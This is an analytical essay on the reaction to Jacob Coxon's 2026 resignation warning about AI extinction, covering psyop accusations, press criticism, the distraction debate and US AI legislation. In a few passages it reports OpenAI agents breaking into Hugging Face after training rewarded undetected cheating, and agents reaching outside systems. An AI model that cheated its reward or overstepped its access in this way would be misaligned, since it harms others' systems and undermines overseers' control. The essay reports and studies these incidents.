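That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down together. He wrote, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported the call. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. The idea of a coordinated slowdown predated the post, since more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had endorsed it in July, according to Johnston.

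Politicians responded quickly, though some were already working on the issue. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting colleagues to a private briefing. The week before, he and Representative Greg Casar had said they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, Common Dreams reported. Two other parents asked Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, what was going on while he was watching his daughter play field hockey. President Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Officials in Beijing accused the American executives of fearmongering.

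### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones

William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril". The newsletter Understanding AI recalls both and says that "for whatever reason" Coxon's message was the one that drew wide attention. Fortune counts at least four times since 2023 that more senior people had said much the same thing.

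Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has the best-known explanation of why the post spread. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, because they held the attention only of people who already cared about AI and then faded. In 2026, he argues, people outside the industry started to think that AI might affect them, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. A post about a fairly ordinary resignation then spread widely, partly because fear is a simple story. Lambert is not defending the warning itself, since he thinks the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing.

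Some evidence supports this. The film-maker Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk in March and was disappointed by its effect, but in September friends and relatives began ringing him to ask how worried they should be. The *Journal* also mentions a summer of protest against data centres and Flock Safety's AI surveillance cameras. Many Americans were therefore annoyed with AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

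This explanation would fit any post that spread. A better test is whether other departures at around the same time drew similar attention, and at least one did not. Joe Benton, who had been on Britain's mathematical olympiad team with Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. His departure drew much less attention, although his public warning ("we may not survive this") came only later. The conditions at the time may therefore have been necessary for a resignation to attract wide attention, but they weren't enough.

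Several things could explain why Coxon's thread drew more attention than earlier warnings. He named two companies, one outcome and a date, whereas Saunders was speaking to a committee and Sharma wrote about AI along with other perils and his own integrity. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning two months before any of them vested. A columnist in Fortune (2026) thought this shielded him from the charge of profiting from the company he was criticising, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. But Kokotajlo had put about $2 million at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024, and the general public barely noticed. Coxon also had the support of a senior colleague, still in his job, who said publicly on the same night that he was right. The others apparently had no such support. It may have mattered more than the thread's wording, because it made one man's opinion look like an admission by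 Anthropic.

Nobody can separate the effect of the post from the effects of other events in those days. Lambert notes that Joe Rogan's interview with Kokotajlo came out on the same day. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident involving its own models that week, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, and Amodei's essay followed at the weekend. Any of these might have led someone to look up existential risk on Wikipedia. The jump that Blue Rose Research reported in the importance of AI may likewise reflect the whole week, or a delayed response to the events of the whole summer, rather than the seven posts on X.

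### The charge that it was a "psyop"

Within a day or two, people on the political right were calling the thread a "psyop", meaning that somebody had staged it to manipulate the public. They usually suggested that the motive was regulatory capture, in which a company encourages rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller competitors cannot. The *Washington Post* reported that the accusers had "little evidence". The law blogger Ann Althouse objected in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) that little evidence is still some evidence, though she regretted that the subject was turning into a fight between left and right. One of her readers claimed that within an hour the thread had 100,000 reposts, including one from every elected Democrat. But the post by Sanders that Lambert links to dates from 11.14 the next morning, about fifteen hours after the thread.

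The charge became more specific on 24 September, when Pirate Wires, a publication on technology and politics, reported that a public relations firm had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. The evidence was an email from the firm dated 9 September and two sources with direct knowledge of the arrangement. Also on 9 September, Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) presents this as proof that the lone-whistleblower story was false.

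If the sources are right, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading. Neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires' questions. He made a narrower claim to the *Washington Post*, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. An email from the day after doesn't contradict that, since publicists routinely approach people who are suddenly in the news. One source claims that DEY. had booked interviews for Soares in advance, to coincide with the announcement. If true, that would be more damaging, because it would mean the firm knew about the announcement beforehand.

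Planning a launch is very different from running a psyop. Lambert, writing two weeks before the Pirate Wires report, called it "opportunistic media coordination" and doubted that anyone involved expected the result. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is harsher. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon sincerely believes what he wrote but belonged to an organised movement skilled at using the media. He means effective altruism, whose followers try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and whose donors pay for much AI safety work. Coxon told the *Journal* that he had consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, that the decision was his, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. A publicist who arranges a CNN interview can't make viewers look up extinction afterwards.

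Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that none of this affects whether Coxon's warning is true. It also mentions another of DEY.'s clients, Timnit Gebru, who is one of the best-known critics of such warnings. The firm was apparently working both for her and for a man who expects AI to kill everyone, which does not fit well with a plot to promote a single view.

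### The campaign against AI safety groups

Tyler Johnston, in turn, investigated who was behind the attacks. He runs the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety commitments, so he was investigating his own opponents. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts spreading the idea that AI safety is a front for something else. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared each day.

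Four of the nine give an idea of the range:

- Effective altruism is a "doomer cult".
- AI safety is a project of the "woke left".
- METR, the testing organisation, is not to be trusted.
- Existing liability law can do the job of new regulation.

All nine jumped straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks that Amodei's essay caused some of the rise, especially in posts about METR.

Johnston found that much of the material came from, or spread through, accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. These accounts included Andreessen Horowitz; Leading the Future, the fund backed by that firm and OpenAI's president; two other groups that oppose regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future; and the *All-In* podcast. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time Trump called fears of AI taking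 over the world "a HOAX". Johnston also lists busy accounts with no known industry links, including a few on the left that dismiss the warnings as hype.

Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial interest in light regulation were prominent in the backlash, but not that they organised it. Allies often say similar things in the same week because they read each other's posts, and the same is true of the people who shared Coxon's thread. Posts about every aspect of AI must have increased after 8 September, and Johnston counted only attacks, so the sudden rise he found doesn't show whether attacks grew faster than the rest of the conversation. A matching collection of posts in Coxon's defence, sorted by the same rules, would have helped.

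Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. In April, months before the resignation, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute had paid for 30 projects by online creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them, and that political funds backed by the industry were already calling such people "doomers". At that rate the institute would spend $1.2 million a year, about a hundredth of what Leading the Future's backers had committed at its launch, though that fund spends on elections as well as persuasion. Both sides were already spending money on the dispute when Coxon's thread brought it a much larger audience.

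### Criticism of the journalists

The other main group of critics thought the press had been gullible. Philip Ball, a science writer, complains in *Prospect* that reporters hardly asked what qualified Coxon and Hubinger to predict the end of humanity, and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. His example is the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, when the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." after Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also questioned Coxon's expertise, saying that asking him about extinction was like asking your air-conditioning technician about climate change.

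Ball's larger complaint is that the industry has spent years teaching the public to see AI as the creation of geniuses, too powerful for anyone else to understand. He thinks talk of extinction makes AI companies look impressive, even though it sounds like an accusation. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who says that if governments regulate "a future fantasy", they neglect the technology that already exists. His argument is the first version of the distraction claim, almost unchanged since 2023.

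The journalist Karl Bode (2026) is angrier. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he accuses the news media of repeating baseless claims from a man who had worked at Anthropic for four months. He thinks the panic helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, and distracts people from the collapse of American regulators. He argues that news organisations like the story because it brings in readers without challenging anyone powerful.

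Bode is right that the thread offered no proof, and the *Fortune* columnist who defended Coxon also wished he had given more detail. But Bode makes the warning sound much sillier than it was by describing Coxon's main fear as software that has already become sentient and is thinking about killing everyone. Coxon made neither claim in the thread. He wrote about what more capable systems might do soon and never mentioned consciousness.

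Not all the reporters were credulous either. In its account of the first week, the *Journal* reported that few industry experts believe AI will cause extinction, and that about a dozen chief executives at a Bay Area event did not take the threat seriously. Ball's complaint is more accurate about live television, where a presenter has seconds to think of a question, than about newspapers.

### Scott Alexander on corporate motives

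The longest reply to the charge of corporate motives came on 15 October from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped Kokotajlo write a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three theories about why companies would want people to fear their products: that fear makes the products seem powerful, that it draws attention away from present harms, and that it helps companies win rules that shut out competitors. He considers all three clearly false, for three reasons.

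He begins with experts who don't work for AI companies. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or higher. (This is compatible with the *Journal*'s remark about a fringe view, because a person can give something a 10 percent chance without believing it will happen.) Hinton and Bengio began warning about the risk without a company to promote. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried.

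Alexander also shows that the executives had these fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he talked about getting rival developers to cooperate so that competition would not lead them to compromise on safety. He makes essentially the same proposal in his 2026 essay.

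The last reason is that such a plot would be a stupid way to run a business. Big Technology makes a similar point about warnings just before a share sale. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* connects the row over Coxon's warning with Anthropic's planned sale.

Alexander makes a strong case that the warnings are sincere, and the 2013 debate is the hardest part of it to dismiss. But sincerity settles less of the dispute than he suggests. A company can honestly fear its own technology and still prefer regulation that suits it. Ball thinks the executives have come to believe their own myth, so he isn't accusing them of lying either. Alexander also refutes the idea that companies warn of extinction to hide present harms. Whether the warnings distract from those harms is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether they are sincere.

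### What people were arguing about

Judging by the commentary, the argument was more about the motives of the people involved than about what governments and companies should do, and least about the evidence that AI is dangerous. No one has counted how much of it went to each topic.

The discussion shifted from substance towards the people involved. In the first few days, a good deal of it was about substance. Hubinger wrote about the lack of a plan, and Lambert explained that he doubts self-improving AI would lead to runaway progress, because people and computing power would still be bottlenecks. Amodei's essay then moved the discussion to policy for about a week. By 24 September, the news was about who had booked Coxon's interviews. Of the four lines of attack listed above, only the one about liability law concerns policy, and the other three are about what sort of people work on AI safety.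 Johnston responded by discussing the attackers' backers, and Alexander's essay, three weeks later, defended motives.

Readers of Coxon's thread had to take his word for what insiders think, so it was natural to ask whether he was honest and what he stood to gain. The Hugging Face attack would have been a better subject, because investigators had published detailed accounts of it in August and people could argue over what it meant without knowing anybody's employer or friends.

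The sides had also changed since 2023. Researchers on present harms had led the early attacks on extinction warnings, and Bender and Stilgoe still made their case. But most of the attacks now came from people who wanted less regulation of any kind and would oppose a law on biased hiring software as readily as a pause on superintelligence. They used "doomer" to argue for leaving AI alone, not for paying attention to other harms. If this quarrel displaced policy work, it displaced work on present harms as well as on extinction risk.

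In a Breakthrough Journal essay later that autumn, two long-standing critics of apocalyptic environmentalism complained that "psychodramas and corporate conspiracies" had overshadowed careful analysis of the risk. They argued that the Hugging Face agents behaved as they did because training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, and because OpenAI had given them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment with the usual safeguards switched off. They saw no sign that the agents had wills of their own, but saw a real danger in what people could do with such tools. They also thought the fixation on extinction had taken time away from catastrophes that would fall short of it, such as a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. This is also a claim about distraction, but the neglected risks are large future disasters rather than present harms.

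The thread was gaining few new views by the end of September. Writers, including Alexander, still mentioned Coxon in October, but surveys of voters in the November midterms showed little sign that his warning had changed how people voted.

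## Records of laws, funding and policy work

Polls and experiments measure what people think, but the distraction claim is also about what governments and donors do. In December 2023, Erich Grunewald was apparently the first to try to check the claim against records of laws and grants. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

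### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Grunewald looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a parallel with environmentalism. He thought each was weak evidence alone, but that together they gave some reason to think attention to existential risk had not yet drawn attention or money away from present harms.

For policy, he relied mainly on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who complained that same month that hypothetical harms were distracting legislators, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The order is weaker evidence now because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The bills are also weak evidence, because introducing one takes a legislator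 very little effort.

Grunewald also reported evidence against his own conclusion. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with bias and false information. Grunewald accepted the summit as some evidence of crowding out but gave it less weight than the executive order, since an international meeting will favour global dangers. That is reasonable, but a summit with only four roundtables on risk is also the kind of setting where one AI risk can push out another.

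The search data allowed a more formal test. Grunewald took Google searches from January 2022 onwards and assumed that interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias depends on interest in existential risk, on interest in AI generally, and on other things he could not observe. In a simple linear form:

interest in the topic = b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI + everything else

Each kind of interest is measured in standard deviations, and b is the effect he wanted to estimate. A value of 0.3 would move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. He estimated b for 14 topics, people and organisations, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero for four of them.

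| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Grunewald named copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion, but called it fairly uninformative because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. "AI ethics", the name of the critics' own field, also has an interval just below zero. That result deserved a mention, although the effect is small and, with 14 estimates, one or so might exclude zero by chance.

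The estimates are causal only if nothing unobserved affects both interest in existential risk and interest in the topic. That assumption is hard to believe in Bender's case. Journalists who covered the extinction statement quoted her reaction to it, so a single news story could lead readers to look up both her and the statement. Her estimate of +0.4 may reflect her becoming better known as a critic of extinction warnings rather than people becoming more curious about biased software. Grunewald conceded that the model was probably missing such influences and called the result weak evidence.

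His figures for Twitter followers have the same problem. People who work on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the warnings of spring 2023 as before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps in followers. Some of the new followers may have been interested in the dispute itself.

The grants are better evidence, because a foundation can't give the same money to two groups. Grunewald listed grants by the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms. The grants cover different numbers of years, so the fairest way to compare them is by amount per year.

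| Donor and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Per year | Grant in 2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $0.11m | $1.33m over 3 years | $0.44m |
| Ford, DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $0.33m | $1.10m over 2 years | $0.55m |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.10m | $0.35m over 2 years | $0.18m |

All three amounts rose, and the Algorithmic Justice League's roughly quadrupled. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. But foundations take months to decide, and Grunewald did not know when in 2023 MacArthur made its grant. He claimed only that the worst and most immediate funding losses had not happened.

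Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism. He doubted the claim, sometimes made by people who defend extinction warnings, that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from the loss of birds and their habitats. He thought that environmentalists who care only about immediate damage are rare, but that those who exist do complain about climate change. They would have grounds to, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. He cited Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, who thought climate change had not been a distraction because rich countries had brought air pollution under control before they turned to climate change. Deaths from air pollution might still have fallen faster without climate change on the agenda, so the comparison does little to show whether one concern distracts from another.

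Readers who objected to the study mostly did not dispute its data. Grunewald had argued that the real disagreement was about how large the risks are. One reader replied that critics such as Gebru and Whittaker see AI as an instrument of oppression, and that a danger that could kill everyone equally does not fit that view. Others answered that the same critics would surely support action against nuclear war or extreme climate change, which could also kill almost everyone. Another reader objected that an AI takeover might leave many people alive. The more serious weakness is the short period the study covers, because Grunewald published it nine months after the pause letter, when few legislatures had had time to pass anything in response.

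### AI laws sorted by harm

The table sorts some of the main laws of 2025 and 2026 by the harm they address. The 2026 California entries come from *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Law | What it does | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States, 2025 | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes | Present |
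| SB 53, California, 2025 | Makes developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Catastrophic |
| SB 243, California, 2025 | Sets safety rules for companion chatbots, including protocols for users at risk of suicide | Present |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Sets safety and reporting duties for the largest developers | Catastrophic |
| Omnibus, European Union, 2026 | Delays duties for high-risk systems; bans AI-made intimate and child abuse imagery | Present |
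| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | Set up certification of AI evaluators and registration of auditors | Either |
| SB 1119, California, 2026 | Adds parental controls and outside audits for companion chatbots | Present |
| SB 947, California, 2026 | Stops employers leaving discipline and dismissals to AI alone | Present |
| Seven data centre laws, California, 2026 | Regulate energy and water use | Present |

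Six of the nine rows concern present harms, and two concern catastrophes. "Catastrophic" is a broader category than existential risk. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, which is far short of extinction. A fuller table would include Connecticut's broad SB 5 and laws in Illinois, Colorado and Texas, which The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists among the states likely to keep setting the baseline for companies.

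The table shows that talk of extinction has not stopped legislatures from acting on present harms. It can't show how many more laws on those harms they would have passed without that talk. The number of rows also doesn't measure importance, since a law on chatbots and a law on the most powerful models may take very different amounts of a legislature's time.

Two decisions that Governor Gavin Newsom of California made in autumn 2025 are weak evidence of crowding out. He signed SB 53 and vetoed a bill on dismissals by AI, but he objected to the second bill because it would burden businesses that used harmless tools, which has nothing to do with extinction. He signed a later bill on the subject, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The timing is little reason to think the post influenced the law, because California's legislature finishes its session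 at the end of August in election years. Legislators had therefore passed all of the 2026 bills before the post, and only Newsom's signature came after it.

The European Omnibus is the clearest example in the table of lawmakers weakening protection against present harms. It delays duties for high-risk systems, including those that companies use for hiring and credit, the kind of software that AI ethics researchers have criticised for years. The European Commission proposed the delay to reduce the burden on companies and because technical standards were not ready. If anything displaced those protections, it was worry about competitiveness. The same law added the bans on abusive imagery, so lawmakers were still working on present harms.

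Richards and colleagues argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year. The limit may be quite high for American states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The trade group that made the count wants fewer state laws, so it had a reason to produce a high count. Even if only half that many had passed, one or two laws on frontier models would be a small part of the total. Congress passes far fewer laws, so the argument is more plausible there.

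### Money and government institutes since 2023

Foundations have continued to fund work on present harms. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for it, without saying over how many years. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a programme of $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and work. The two sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. Both are also promises, and they don't show how much these foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

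Opponents of strict AI rules have funding on a similar scale. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, the political fund Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. An organisation that works on biased software probably has more to fear from that fund than from a rival charity that studies superintelligence.

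Britain's AI Safety Institute is a better example of one risk displacing another. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A count of laws would miss an explicit choice like this within a single institution. But present harms remained part of the institute's work, since it also set up a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse imagery. The government presented the change as a matter of national security, and it may have had more to do with the politics of that winter than with warnings about extinction.

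The American institute has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 it joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. The agencies advised developers to limit what agents can reach on a network and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. It's hard to say which kind of risk this work addresses. Agents had already broken into outside systems, which is a present harm, but people who fear a loss of control would ask for the same precautions.

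### Whether politicians follow online attention

Online arguments can affect laws only if politicians notice them. *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), by Pablo Barberá, Andreu Casas and colleagues, provides the best general evidence on whether they do. The researchers collected tweets from 2013 and 2014 by members of Congress, news organisations, supporters of each party and the wider public. They used software to sort the tweets by topic, then examined whose attention to each topic changed first. Members of Congress were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, and they responded more to their own supporters than to the general public.

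The study could not rule out that an outside event prompted everyone to tweet, with politicians responding a little later than the rest. It also measured what members tweeted about, and a senator can tweet about a subject without ever drafting a bill on it.

In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White used an experiment to separate the effect of news stories from that of outside events. They recruited 48 American news outlets, most of them small. Small groups of outlets agreed to publish stories on a broad subject, such as immigration or jobs, in whichever of two weeks the researchers picked at random. On the first day, Twitter posts on the subject rose by about a fifth. Over the week, the extra posts came to about 63 percent of an ordinary day's total.

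That is strong evidence that news coverage increases public discussion, but the experiment did not test whether politicians responded. Together, the two studies suggest that news stories can prompt public posts, which can in turn prompt politicians to post. Neither study examined whether this leads to laws or dealt with AI.

Coxon's thread reached politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television the next day that he had read all of it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a broader reaction in Congress than the one after earlier warnings by AI company staff, including from members who rarely press the subject. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller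 number of Republicans joined them. This fits the finding that politicians follow online discussion. But Cruz and others already had bills in progress, and the thread gave them an occasion to talk about those bills.

### Congress between the post and the election

Most of the proposals politicians promoted in September were older than the post. The table combines dates from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) with later reports.

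| Proposal | When it began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing programme (Hawley and Blumenthal) | 2025 | The sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Catastrophic-risk bill (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Under way by July 2026 | Talks stalled in late September |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | July | Trahan began rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | July | Lieu plans to push for it in the next Congress |
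| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Announced 3 September | The sponsors introduced it later that month |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Announced 9 September | Still a proposal in November |

Only the last of these came after Coxon's thread, one day later, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the warnings had revived existing proposals. He also described some new efforts, such as a caucus of House members concerned with small AI businesses. The thread's main effect on Congress seems to have been drawing attention to bills that members had already written.

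No safety bill passed. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, for a bill requiring an emergency off switch in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Paul said Congress should understand the technology first and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that checks prescriptions. He offered a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy refused as another delay. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection stopped a safety bill by the Democrat Mark Warner two weeks later.

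The most promising talks, between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, stalled in the same week. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that his committee could not take it up before the election. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson had already said Congress should not rush, and members were about to leave for six weeks.

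The AI measure that came closest to passing that month was the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on electricity costs that aimed to make companies pay for the new power infrastructure that data centres need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3. In the Senate it won 57 of the 60 votes it needed, because most Democrats objected that it only asked state regulators to consider such rules, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. So at the height of public alarm about extinction, senators held a recorded vote on a present harm, while the two safety bills were each blocked by an objection. The approaching election probably explains this better than senators' views of the risks. Ohio's Republican senator Jon Husted, who promoted the bill, was in a close race in which data centres were a major issue.

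The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Reuters pointed out that the accord lists no consequences for a company that breaks it. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

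Hearings and investigations moved a little faster than bills. A Senate subcommittee led by the Republican Josh Hawley discussed AI agents on 30 September. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, marketing and privacy policies. In September, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) had asked in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws. The FTC's investigation uses existing law in this way, though under a Republican administration. The same demands cover both dangerous incidents and ordinary consumer complaints, so neither issue took investigators away from the other.

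### After the election

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and Trump can veto whatever passes. According to the National Law Review, oversight is likely to come before legislation, and many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election.

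Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits that also includes protections for electricity customers. Both actions address present harms and came two months after the extinction warning with the largest audience so far.

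More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that leading Democrats called for restrictions again late in the month, this time in response to press reports of safety alarms inside AI companies.

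Much of Washington's attention to AI that November went to a scandal at Nvidia and an argument about the company's chip sales to China, rather than to extinction risk or the harms that AI ethics researchers study. Both parties wanted tighter export controls in the annual defence bill. Chips also took up hearing time, with committees in both chambers scheduling testimony from Nvidia's chief executive for early December.

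The investigations planned for 2027 are similarly mixed. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) collect the ones members of Congress have promised in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Entries from the last week of November include Google's dealings with schools, surveillance technology at the Department of Homeland Security, and Nvidia. Lau and colleagues list AI companies, data centres, elections and Elon Musk's Starlink among the other subjects. Existential risk and biased software will both have to compete with these for attention.

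### Whether the quarrel cost policy work

Direct evidence for the third version of the distraction claim could be a congressional aide describing a coalition that broke up after an argument on X, or a diary showing how many meetings a campaign group spent answering attacks. Nobody quoted in the reports on the stalled bills makes such a complaint. The politicians involved instead cited disagreement between the parties, fear of broad mandates, competition with China and too few days before the election. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because senators rarely attribute a delay to their staff arguing online, and reporters had little reason to ask.

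Hawley came closest to complaining about distraction. At his hearing, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and would rather discuss how to hold companies responsible than hear more "talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He was accusing executives of using the subject to avoid blame, but he was also using the attention it had brought to promote his bill, which would make companies liable for what their agents do. In his case, talk of existential risk seems to have helped policy work.

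One online argument in October visibly affected a draft bill. Anthropic had circulated the draft among a few congressional offices, and *Politico* obtained a copy. It would have let the government ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage. It would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. People in AI safety criticized the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI wrote on X that it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied there that the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The argument may have had this effect because it was about the text of a bill, whereas most of the September quarrel was about people's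 motives.

People concerned with the two kinds of risk are most likely to come into conflict over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked state laws on both deepfakes and frontier models, so both camps had reason to oppose it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A later bill could still divide the camps, for example by offering strong federal rules on catastrophic risk in return for cancelling state laws on chatbots or hiring.

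The FRONTIER Act did not go that far. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about risks, which mainly concern the most powerful models. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws survive. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants to leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government. The two groups of risks would then rarely compete for the same committee's time.

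Several Democrats wanted a special House committee on AI, which could have dealt with both kinds of risk. Lau and colleagues report that by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own areas of responsibility. This ordinary rivalry in Congress may delay legislation more than social media posts about doomers do.

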